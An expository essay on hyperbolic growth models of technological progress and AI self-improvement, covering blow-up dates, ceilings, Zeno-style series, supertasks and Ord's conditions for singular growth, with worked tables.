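# Finite limits on computing power and population in hyperbolic models of technological progress

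## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth, and the two kinds of limit

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists, demographers and computer scientists have used hyperbolic curves to describe world population (most famously in an equation of 1960), economic output and, more recently, the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) if AI systems come to do the research that produces their successors. Some of these curves have fitted a stretch of history well, and others follow from assumptions that look modest. But they all go to infinity, which is impossible because the world has only a finite number of people and computers.

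People draw different conclusions from the infinity in hyperbolic models. Some take it as proof that the model was wrong from the start. Others would add an upper limit to the equation, and still others keep the equation unchanged but trust it only up to some date. Choosing between these views takes a little mathematics.

### The growth equation

Most of these models come down to one differential equation, a formula that ties the speed at which something grows to how much of it there already is:

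dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the thing that grows, such as the number of people or the capability of an AI system, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time, t. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly A affects its own growth, so doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sorts the outcomes by this exponent. At p = 0, there is no feedback and A rises in a straight line. At p = 1/2, A grows with the square of time.

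When p = 1, twice as much A means twice as much growth, so A always grows by the same percentage. The solution is the familiar exponential,

A = A₀e^(kt)

where A₀ is the starting amount. The doubling time is about 0.69/k and never changes. With k at 0.1 per year, A doubles every 6.9 years for as long as the equation holds. It will pass any level eventually, but there is no date at which it is infinite.

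When p = 2, twice as much A means four times as much growth. Dividing both sides of the equation by A² and integrating gives

1/A = 1/A₀ − kt

This is the easiest place to see where the infinity comes from. The reciprocal, 1/A, falls along a straight line, and a falling straight line hits zero. When 1/A is zero, A is infinite. That happens at

t* = 1/(kA₀)

which is the blow-up date. The solution can also take the form A = 1/(k(t* − t)), so A depends only on k and the time left before t*. Halve the time left and A doubles, which is why each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

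The blow-up occurs for any p above 1, not just p = 2, at time 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)). Each doubling is shorter than the last by a factor of 2^(p−1). With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, the blow-up comes after 10 years for p = 2, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01.

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of long-run history is the standard illustration of why p might be above 1. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives a compact version of it. More people have more ideas, so the percentage growth of technology rises in proportion to population. Better technology feeds more people, so the percentage growth of population follows that of technology. Together, these two assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to its own square, even though neither involves anything infinite.

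The clean break at p = 1 is partly an artefact of using a power of A. Ord replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A) and asks how long the climb takes. A small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up all the gains from A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If that sum is finite, A passes every finite level before a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth, and hyperbolic growth is one kind of it. If the sum is infinite, A stays finite at every date, however steep the curve. The standard example is f(A) = A log A, which makes A grow as a double exponential (an exponential of an exponential). This growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential, but it is not singular. A slightly faster-growing f(A) can make it singular. Sandberg reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found this while modelling computers that speed up their own improvement.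 A logarithm to the first power gave a double exponential, while a squared logarithm gave an infinity.

### A limit in time and a limit in amount

The third shape is the S-curve, or logistic curve:

dA/dt = cA(K − A)

K is a ceiling on A, and c is a constant. While A is small, the bracket is nearly equal to K and growth is close to exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Sandberg considers this the natural equation for knowledge if the universe contains a finite number of useful facts and the remaining ones get harder to find.

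Every curve in the table starts at 1 and initially grows at about 10% a year. The last column shows the hyperbolic equation with p = 2 and its right-hand side multiplied by (1 − A/K), where the ceiling K is 1,000, as it is for the logistic curve.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2 | 2.00 |
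| 9 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 10 | 9.78 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 2.69 | 100 | 70 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.72 | no finite value | 184 |
| 11 | 3.00 | 3.00 | none | 1,000 |
| 50 | 148 | 130 | none | 1,000 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 957 | none | 1,000 |
| 150 | 3.3 million | 999.7 | none | 1,000 |

This table shows two kinds of limit, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. The pure hyperbola has a limit in time, a vertical asymptote at year 10 that the curve approaches but never crosses. The amount, A, has no limit and exceeds every finite number before year 10. The logistic curve has a limit in amount, a ceiling of 1,000, but it has no limit in time and continues forever just below that ceiling.

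The last column shows that adding a ceiling to hyperbolic growth removes the vertical asymptote. The curve reaches 184 at year 10, passes half its ceiling about 18 days later, and then flattens out. The ceiling keeps the curve finite, but the curve still rises very suddenly, very close to the date on which it would otherwise have become infinite.

Exponential growth has no ceiling either, and the exponential column passes 3 million by year 150. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which any growing exponential eventually exceeds. If the existence of a finite bound is enough to discredit a growth model, it discredits exponential growth too, and most of economics with it. The hyperbola would reach a bound sooner, hitting 1,000 in year 9.99 in this example, compared with year 69 for the exponential.

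With that in place, the question about finite resources comes apart into three.

A hyperbolic model requires infinite resources only at t* itself. At every earlier date the value is finite, and anyone who uses the curve in the table only as far as year 9 is assuming just a tenfold rise. The finite values do become absurd quickly, with A reaching about a million five minutes before t*.

The hyperbolic growth equation is consistent without a ceiling. If the quantity is physical, such as people or machines, its growth must depart from the equation before t*, the time at which the equation makes it infinite. A ceiling is one way this could happen. Growth could also slow to an exponential or become proportional to the cube of time, or the quantity could collapse.

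A ceiling would refute the hyperbolic model as a description of all time. Whether the model can still describe some period depends on how high the ceiling is. With a ceiling of 1,000, the last two columns stay within about 2% of each other until A has grown tenfold. With a ceiling of a million, they stay within 1% until A has grown a thousandfold.

### What people mean by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, such as a blow-up date. Futurists borrowed the word, which then picked up other meanings. Sandberg complains that because of the name, people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

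The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge did most to spread the term "singularity". His 1993 essay describes it as a point where old models must be discarded and a new reality takes over. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected commentaries on the idea, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used his to separate three claims. Verticality means that technological progress at some point becomes so fast that its graph looks vertical. Superintelligence means that someone creates minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability means that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. Bostrom asked whether it would still be a singularity if verticality and superintelligence came true but unpredictability failed. This is a question about definitions, but people who answer it differently will misunderstand each other. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had already noted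 that a singularity defined by prediction depends on who is predicting.

None of the three claims involves an infinite quantity. In his reply to the commentaries, Vinge said explicitly that nothing in his version becomes infinite, and conceded that suggesting otherwise was probably the name's greatest weakness. He considered vertical growth a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Hanson quotes the analogy behind this view, which is that natural selection tests designs in living organisms, humans test them much faster by imagining them, and computers could run the same tests faster still. The analogy supports a large jump in speed but gives no reason to expect a vertical asymptote.

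Sandberg's own list, drawn from the wider literature, has nine meanings:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves technology
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter still
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a shift to new forms of organisation
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the inflexion point of a logistic curve
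- infinite progress in a finite time

Only the last definition requires an infinity, and Sandberg writes that "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory holds that a collapsing universe would process infinite information before its final crunch. The inflexion-point definition is unusual because it presupposes a ceiling. It places the singularity at the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, which is year 69 for the logistic curve in the table. Other definitions don't involve a growth curve. The philosopher David Thorstad defines the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

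So even a sound argument that infinite progress is impossible contradicts very few people's beliefs. It still matters for the hyperbolic models, because their equations do go to infinity.

### How far a model has to hold

Physicists are used to equations that give infinite values. In Newton's theory, the pull between two point masses grows without bound as the distance between them shrinks to zero. General relativity gives an infinite curvature of space and time at the centre of a black hole. Astronomers still use both theories for planets and stars, and treat the infinities as marking where the theories stop applying. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) appealed to the same usage, in which a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost and nothing there has to be infinite.

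Sandberg applies this to growth models and cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted curves with a blow-up date to population and economic data. They write that singularities in general "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". On this view, a hyperbolic model should be judged much more by how well it fits the past and present, where its values are finite, than by its behaviour at t*.

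Some growth theorists have taken the opposite view. Sandberg describes a paper that sets two conditions for a plausible model of knowledge growth. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite date in the future, and it must not start from zero at a finite date in the past. Growth with p above 1 breaks the first condition. Growth with p below 1 breaks the second, because the curve run backwards reaches zero after a finite time. So p must be exactly 1. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is strange, since it fixes an empirical quantity exactly without using any data. It depends entirely on requiring one simple equation to hold for all time. Sandberg sees no good reason to impose that on a highly abstract model of a complicated process, and his position seems the stronger one.

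Ord takes a similar view of AI. He is not sure that anyone working on these models expects the predicted infinity to happen. An equation can leave out a term, such as the effect of overcrowding, that is tiny at first but later dominates. In the last column of the table, the extra factor starts at 0.999 and makes almost no difference for nine years. A hyperbola might fit only briefly and still cover many orders of magnitude of capability. Ord would count that as success if it predicted this growth better than equally simple alternatives.

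A modeller who says that hyperbolic growth will continue until something stops it has said very little unless they also give some idea of where it will stop. Early data can't show this, because growth with a ceiling can look almost the same as growth without one. After ten years, the exponential and logistic curves in the table differ by less than 0.1%, even though only the logistic curve has a ceiling. The most dramatic forecasts also come from the part of the hyperbolic curve closest to t*, where there is least reason to trust the model.

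According to the encyclopaedia article *Technological singularity*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that improvement in a given technology tends to follow an S-curve and level off rather than continue hyperbolically. This is a good reason to expect limits on particular technologies, but a weaker reason to expect one on technology as a whole. A 1975 study by Meyer and Vallée, included in Sandberg's survey, argued that growth in such things as power, speed and typesetting had been super-exponential and probably hyperbolic, and that the overall curve was made of smaller logistic curves, each for a single technology. Meyer and Vallée also thought infinite growth was not feasible, and expected the hyperbola to end in "soft regulation" or in catastrophe.

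Their uncertainty about the ending is typical. If a hyperbola has fitted well so far, the model must fail by t* at the latest, but the equation doesn't show what happens next. One study of city growth in the survey found that many measures of wealth and innovation rise faster than population, which leads to a blow-up date in the study's growth equation. The researchers expected resources to run short first and growth to turn into collapse, unless an innovation reset the conditions and let the city start again from a larger size. But a larger city reaches its next crisis sooner, so each innovation would have to arrive after a shorter interval than the last, and the intervals add up to a finite time.

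## Zeno's paradox and the sum of ever shorter steps

One of the oldest puzzles in philosophy involves infinitely many intervals that add up to a finite time. Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BCE, described a race in which Achilles chases a tortoise that has a head start. By the time Achilles reaches the tortoise's starting point, it has crawled a little further, and by the time he reaches that new place, it has moved on again. There is always another place for Achilles to reach, so it seems that he can never catch up.

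A worked example from Underground Mathematics, a teaching website, gives the tortoise a start of 100 metres and makes Achilles a hundred times faster. He has to run 100 metres, then 1 metre, then 1 centimetre, and so on:

100 + 1 + 0.01 + 0.0001 + … = 101.0101… metres

At 100 metres a minute, this takes Achilles one minute and 0.6 seconds. Zeno was right that he must pass through infinitely many places, but wrong to assume that this would take forever.

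The distances form a geometric series, in which each term is a fixed fraction, r, of the one before. If the first term is a and r is between 0 and 1, the total is a/(1 − r). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes* explains, the sum of an infinite series is defined as the number that its running totals approach. Finding the sum therefore doesn't require adding infinitely many terms. For 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, the running totals are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. Each falls short of 1 by the last term added, which shrinks towards zero, so the sum is 1.

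### Doublings on a hyperbola

The simplest hyperbola, with p = 2, has the same structure. It has the form N = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant, so N doubles whenever the time left halves. When R years remain, the next doubling therefore takes R/2, the one after that takes R/4, and the total is

R/2 + R/4 + R/8 + … = R

If 16 years remain, the doublings of N take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, then six months, and so on. After ten doublings, N is 1,024 times as large and less than six days remain.

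For other growth exponents above 1, only the fraction changes. When p = 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. With 100 years left, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, and infinitely many more fit into the remaining 93.3 years.

### Computers that design faster computers

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a mechanism that might produce such a series, a "speed explosion" (*The Singularity*, 2010). Suppose computing speed doubles at regular intervals and AI systems take over the design of new processors. Faster processors make the AI designers faster, so they finish the next processors sooner.

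Chalmers quotes a short version that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Each doubling of speed takes two subjective years of work, meaning two years from the designers' point of view. The first doubling also takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The speeds at the end of each doubling lie on the hyperbola 4/(4 − t). The machines are twice as fast after two years, four times as fast after three, and eight times as fast after three and a half. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

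In this version, the designers keep working at the old speed until the next generation is ready. If they could use every small improvement immediately, the same assumptions would give a blow-up after 2.9 years instead of 4. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses this continuous form. With an initial doubling time of 18 months, its model goes to infinity about 2.16 years after AI replaces the human engineers.

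Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work doesn't endorse its argument from hardware trends. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considers how much the chipmaker Intel would slow down if its engineers had only 1998 computers, and guesses that progress would not fall back to anything like its 1998 pace. If so, chip design doesn't speed up in proportion to the speed of the engineers' computers. But faster computers don't make human engineers think faster, so this is weaker evidence about machines that do all the work themselves.

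Chalmers credits the original argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Solomonoff's model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is less tidy than Yudkowsky's series but more interesting, because it includes the cost of computing. It assumes that this cost halves about every four years. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the research community is twice as large, and the halving time drops to two years. Cheaper computing then makes more artificial scientists affordable, and they bring the cost down faster still.

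Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let s be the amount spent each year. Then

dc/dt = sx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The constant a is about 0.173 per year, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + s

For large c the squared term dominates, and growth is close to hyperbolic with p = 2. Solomonoff found that c becomes infinite for any positive amount of spending. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole original community at starting prices, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

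In Solomonoff's main scenario the budget is $10 million a year, so an infinite research community would cost about $110 million in total. A finite supply of money doesn't prevent the blow-up in this model, because the price of computing falls to zero.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, and wrote that such infinities usually indicate a breakdown of the equations. He forecast instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. That forecast still depends heavily on the steepest part of the curve. In the $10 million scenario, c reaches 10 about 14 months before the blow-up date and reaches 100 only about six weeks before it. Solomonoff also noted that costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, had replaced older ones. For technologies that nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have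 a faith based on performance of the past".

### Shrinking gaps are not enough

*A Mathematical Proof of the Singularity* (Morris, 2013) extends the comparison with Achilles from computers to all inventions. The essay, which calls the blow-up date "T time", appeared on 1 April and is at least half a joke. But it presents its argument as a proof, and its mistake is easy to make.

Morris supposes that infinitely many inventions are possible and numbers them. Each invention makes the next one easier, so the time between inventions keeps shrinking. Morris takes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's exponential graphs as evidence. Morris argues that, as with Achilles, infinitely many shrinking intervals must add up to a finite time, T. After T, people have invented everything that can be invented and no further change is possible.

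Shrinking gaps don't guarantee a finite total. Suppose that the first invention takes 1 unit of time, the second takes 1/2, the third takes 1/3, and so on. These gaps shrink all the way towards zero, but their sum, the harmonic series, has no upper bound. Grouping the terms makes this clear:

1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …

The first bracket is more than 1/4 + 1/4, which is 1/2. The second is more than four times 1/8, which is also 1/2. Each further bracket has twice as many terms as the last and again adds more than 1/2. There are infinitely many brackets, so the total grows without limit, but it grows very slowly. A thousand inventions take about 7.5 units of time and a million take about 14.4. After 100 units the number of inventions is still finite, though it has 44 digits.

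Whether the gaps between inventions add up to a finite time depends on how quickly they shrink. If the gap before invention number n is 1/n^p, inventions arrive at a rate of about n^p per unit of time. This is the growth equation with the number of inventions in place of A and the same growth exponent.

| Gap before invention n | Growth exponent, p | Time for 1,000 inventions | Time for 1 million | Time for infinitely many |
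|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.5 | 61.8 | 1,999 | no finite total |
| 1/n | 1 | 7.49 | 14.39 | no finite total |
| 1/n^1.1 | 1.1 | 5.57 | 8.07 | 10.58 |
| 1/n² | 2 | 1.6439 | 1.6449 | 1.6449 |

The gaps shrink in every row, including the top one, where growth is slower than exponential. Gaps of 1/n correspond to exponential growth, which is what Kurzweil's graphs show, and Morris's argument fails in that case. A patchy record of past inventions would also make it hard to distinguish p = 1 from p = 1.1, even though only p = 1.1 leads to a blow-up.

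A stronger assumption would repair the sum. If every gap were at most 90% of the one before, the total could not exceed ten times the first gap. Yudkowsky's series passes this kind of test, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. The harmonic series fails it, since its successive ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which get as close to 1 as one likes. (The test is stricter than it needs to be, as gaps of 1/n² also fail it but have a finite sum.)

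Even if T is finite, Morris's conclusion doesn't follow, because making infinitely many inventions is different from making all of them. If inventors worked only on the even-numbered ones, they could make infinitely many by time T and still leave infinitely many unmade. Numbering the inventions in the order people make them would avoid this, but then the list includes only inventions that people do make. And if the number of possible inventions is finite, the total time is finite as long as each one takes a finite time, even if the gaps don't shrink.

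### Where the comparison with Achilles breaks down

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't make Morris's mistake, since its times do add up to four years. But Achilles is a misleading model for it. He runs a bounded distance at a constant speed, and each stage is shorter than the last because there is less ground left to cover. The stages are only a way of dividing up the run, which could equally be described as a single movement of 101 metres.

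Aristotle's answer to Zeno was roughly that the path is only potentially infinite, because at any moment people have divided it into a finite number of parts. Modern mathematics allows a path to have infinitely many parts. But some philosophers still deny that Achilles performs infinitely many acts in any interesting sense. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* describes their view that the stages are "pseudo-acts", pieces of one process.

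In Yudkowsky's example, each doubling is a separate physical act, because somebody has to design and make a new processor. Each doubling takes two subjective years of work, as the first one did, and fits into less calendar time only because the designers are faster. After 20 doublings, they are about a million times as fast as at the start, and they must finish the next generation in one of the two minutes left before the end of the fourth year. Unlike Achilles, they would have to do an infinite amount of work by then, at speeds that increase without limit.

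The generation time, or the time one turn of the loop takes, therefore has to shrink towards zero. Ord proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that singular growth always requires this. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the series at some point, but argues that it might first push speed and intelligence far beyond human levels. Ten doublings, for example, take four years minus a day and a half and make the machines 1,024 times as fast. If the series stopped there, the machines would not reach infinite speed but would still have that gain, provided that the first ten generations could be completed on schedule.

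In 1964 the philosopher José Benardete imagined a spaceship that keeps doubling its speed, which is a closer analogy to hyperbolic growth than Achilles. If the ship covers its first million kilometres in half an hour, the next million in a quarter of an hour, and so on, the times add up to one hour. Achilles' times also have a finite sum, but his positions approach a definite point, 101.01 metres from the start, while the ship passes every finite distance before the hour is up. It therefore has no possible position at the end of the hour, just as a hyperbola has no finite value at t*.

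### Infinitely many acts in a finite time

A supertask is an infinite sequence of steps completed in a finite time. The philosopher J. F. Thomson coined the term in 1954 and tried to show that supertasks are logically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) describes his best-known example, a lamp that starts switched off. Someone switches it on after one minute, off after another half minute, on after another quarter minute, and so on. The intervals add up to two minutes, and the puzzle is whether the lamp is on or off at that point.

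It seems the lamp can't be on, because every time the person switched it on they later switched it off. By the same reasoning it can't be off. But a lamp has to be one or the other, so Thomson concluded that the task was contradictory.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that Thomson's description covers only the moments before two minutes. The person follows every "on" with an "off" during that time, but this doesn't determine whether the lamp is on or off at exactly two minutes. The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton later showed how either state could result. In their example, a ball bounces on a metal plate, with each bounce lasting half as long as the one before, and comes to rest after two minutes. The lamp ends up on if contact with the plate completes its circuit, and off if contact breaks it.

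Benacerraf's reply seems right, and it removes one objection to hyperbolic growth, because infinitely many doublings before t* involve no contradiction. It also means that the equation, which describes only the time before t*, gives no information about t* or anything later. Morris's claim that nothing can change after T would therefore need a separate argument.

The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a similar gap in the usual answer to Zeno. Achilles' positions at every earlier moment don't logically determine where he is at the moment he is due to arrive. To fill the gap, we have to assume that he moves continuously, without jumping, so that he must be at the point his earlier positions approach. This assumption doesn't help with a hyperbola, because its earlier values don't approach any finite number.

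A quantity that grows without limit before t* need not be infinite at t*, and could even be zero. In a puzzle from the mathematician John Littlewood, someone puts balls 1 to 10 into a jar and takes out ball 1, then puts in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and continues ever faster so that infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. Each step adds nine balls on balance, so the number in the jar passes every finite level. Littlewood's answer was that the jar ends up empty, because every ball comes out at the step with its own number. This assumes that balls stay out once removed.

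Some philosophers, including Max Black in 1950, have made the more basic objection that nobody can complete a task with no last step. Thomson, and later Earman and Norton, replied that "complete" can mean either doing the final step or doing every step. These amount to the same thing for a finite task, but in a supertask every step can be done even though there is no final step. In Yudkowsky's series, every generation of machines is completed within the four years, but there is no final generation that could be infinitely fast.

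None of this makes a supertask physically possible. The standard examples avoid contradiction by assuming conditions that may not exist in the real world. The philosopher Jon Pérez Laraudogoita described a row of infinitely many balls of equal mass that pass a single knock from one to the next, all within one second. No ball moves faster than the first, and the row fits into a bounded space. But to fit, the balls must get smaller without limit, so their density has no upper bound.

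The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra met the same difficulty with a computer in a playful note, *A computer to think about* (Dijkstra, 1985). His imagined machine takes one second for its first iteration and doubles its speed at each one after that, so a program with infinitely many iterations would finish in two seconds. Dijkstra imagines a mathematician objecting that the machine would have no consistent state just after two seconds. Benacerraf's reply answers this objection, because the state is unspecified rather than contradictory. Dijkstra also imagines a physicist pointing out that signals inside the machine can't travel faster than light. The machine must therefore halve its size each time it doubles its speed, and after two seconds it would have shrunk to nothing.

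## The minimum time each improvement takes

Dijkstra's shrinking computer is an extreme version of the ordinary problem that improvements take time. Before a new generation of AI systems can speed up research, people or machines have to design, train and test it. The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out this delay, because it lets every gain in A, however small, speed up growth immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds the delay and finds that it makes a vertical asymptote much harder to get.

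### Between exponential and singular growth

Even without a delay, growth can keep speeding up for ever while A stays finite, as when dA/dt = A log A. The time A takes to reach a given level is then the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A). This rises extremely slowly but has no upper bound.

With time in years, natural logarithms and A starting at 2, the first doubling of A takes 0.69 years, the second takes 0.41 and the third takes 0.29. Doubling number n takes log((n + 1)/n) years, which is close to 1/n for large n, so the total time grows without bound, like the harmonic series. A thousand doublings take 6.9 years and a million take 13.8.

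With the logarithm squared, and A again starting at 2, growth is slower to begin with, but A becomes infinite after 1.44 years.

Moravec came across this boundary by accident in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which models knowledge as growing at a rate that depends on the world's computing power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the number of computers and the power of each one both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec had expected no such blow-up between these two cases, but couldn't solve the equations there.

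Moravec showed in a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), that multiplying A log A by log(log A) turns the double exponential into a triple one. Each further logarithm adds another exponential without causing a blow-up, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings the blow-up back. Kendiukhov used the same integral test in 2020 and regretted that no single function marks the boundary between growth that blows up and growth that doesn't.

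For continuous growth, the range between exponential and singular is narrow. Ord describes one way growth could fall within it. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because researchers learn a little from each other. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had made a similar argument in 2003, and preferred this form partly because he found it hard to see how we could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". But growth can easily fall outside this range if researchers duplicate each other's work or new ideas get harder to find.

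Curves with the same blow-up date can also differ greatly in height beforehand. The following three all become infinite after exactly one year. One of Moravec's, e^(t/(1 − t)), passes 30 million about 20 days before the end. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t) reaches that level only in the last second or so. The solution of dA/dt = e^A, starting from zero, has reached just 17 with one second left, even though its f(A) eventually grows faster than any power of A.

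### Loops of fixed length

Real feedback often happens in steps. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume steps up about every tenth of a second. We rarely notice these steps because they are so short, but in AI development they can last for months or years.

To describe growth in steps, let n count the turns of the loop, and let each turn add an amount that depends on the current level:

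Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every turn takes the same time, A stays finite at every date, however fast f grows. Only finitely many turns fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

The table compares the continuous equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, with two versions that move in steps. One version runs one loop a year, which adds A², and the other runs ten loops a year, each of which adds a tenth of A².

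| Year | Continuous | Ten loops a year | One loop a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.29 | 1 |
| 1 | no finite value | 6.13 | 2 |
| 1.5 | none | about 16,000 | 2 |
| 2 | none | a number with 104 digits | 6 |
| 6 | none | a number with 113 trillion digits | 10.7 trillion |

Both stepped versions are double exponentials, in which the number of digits roughly doubles with every loop, and neither has a vertical asymptote. With loops of fixed length, a simple square produces this kind of growth, whereas the continuous setting needed a carefully chosen function such as A log A. Ord therefore regards super-exponential growth without a blow-up as the default rather than a curiosity.

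Laboratories may use what they have learned before a whole loop finishes. Ord also considers a model in which growth is continuous but depends on the value of A a fixed time T earlier. In this model too, A stays finite at every finite time. During the first period of length T, growth depends only on values from before the start, which are finite, so A is still finite when the period ends. The same reasoning applies to each later period.

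Researchers who model innovation as combination had already found the same difference between stepwise and continuous growth. In their models, people make new things by combining existing ones, so every new item adds to the possible combinations. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) starts with two items and creates every possible combination at each step. The totals are 2, 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38. They never become infinite, because each step adds a finite number.

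Cortês and colleagues nevertheless call the lack of a blow-up an artefact of the model's time steps. They argue that a new item can replace an old one in any existing combination, so it at least doubles the number of possibilities. Each item should therefore arrive in at most half the time of the one before, and infinitely many should arrive within twice the time the first one takes. The argument fails only when the doubling time becomes shorter than one time step.

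In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of model. They regard the steps as real and the blow-up as a product of the continuous approximation. Which reading is right depends on what a step represents. The absence of a blow-up means little if a modeller has divided time into years only for convenience. But if a step is the time needed to train a new AI system, the continuous equation leaves out a real delay.

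### Loops that get shorter

An AI system that speeds up research might also shorten the loop. To allow for this, Ord gives each turn its own generation time, Tₙ, and its own gain, ΔAₙ. His theorem is that A has a blow-up date if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite (the "Zeno condition")
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite (the "boundlessness condition")

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds it. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many turns happen before some finite date, and A passes every finite level by then.

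A loop that easily meets one condition still won't blow up if it fails the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. There is no blow-up, because the harmonic series has no finite total. The second loop does blow up, even though turn n adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter than in the first loop.

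If time is measured in years and the multiplying loop starts at A = 1, A has 620 digits after four turns, or 2.1 years. The adding loop blows up after 100.6 years, but by year 64 it has gained only about 100. It takes roughly 10^434 turns to gain 1,000, and by then the blow-up is less than two days away. The multiplying loop has no blow-up date, yet it is higher for practically the whole century.

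So the theorem determines whether a curve has a vertical asymptote, but not which of two curves is more dramatic over any period that people could live through. Ord admits that classifying growth by its behaviour at infinity might be misleading if the model stops holding at some finite level. He hopes the classes will still be useful, and points out that computer scientists make a similar idealisation when they classify algorithms by their running time on arbitrarily large inputs, even though the observable universe limits the size of real inputs.

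The theorem also gives a simple reading of Moravec's threshold. Suppose every generation of machines does the same amount of work to design the next, but faster. If generation n is n times as fast as the original, the generation times form the harmonic series, whose sum is infinite, so there is no blow-up. For a blow-up, the speed-up has to grow slightly faster than n log n log(log n)…, with as many logarithms as one likes. Doubling the speed at every generation, as in Yudkowsky's series, is more than enough.

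A forecast by Bellina and colleagues shows why it matters whether the steps have a fixed length. They fitted a curve to 27 "canonical milestones", from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The continuous version goes to infinity in about 2057, give or take 18 years. Moving forward one milestone at a time, they got 2045 for the next milestone and 2065 for the one after. Since 2065 is later than 2057, they concluded that the idea of a singularity doesn't apply to the discrete model.

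They are right about combinatorial models with a fixed time step, but the steps in this forecast shrink. Each milestone raises the rate of progress by 51%, so each gap is 66% as long as the one before. The gaps from 2015 onwards are about 30, 20 and 13 years, and the infinite series adds up to 88 years. Each milestone also adds one to the count, so both of Ord's conditions hold. Moving in steps delays the blow-up by 46 years, to about 2103, but doesn't prevent it.

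### A floor on the generation time

A minimum generation time would reliably prevent a blow-up. If each generation takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many can happen before any given date.

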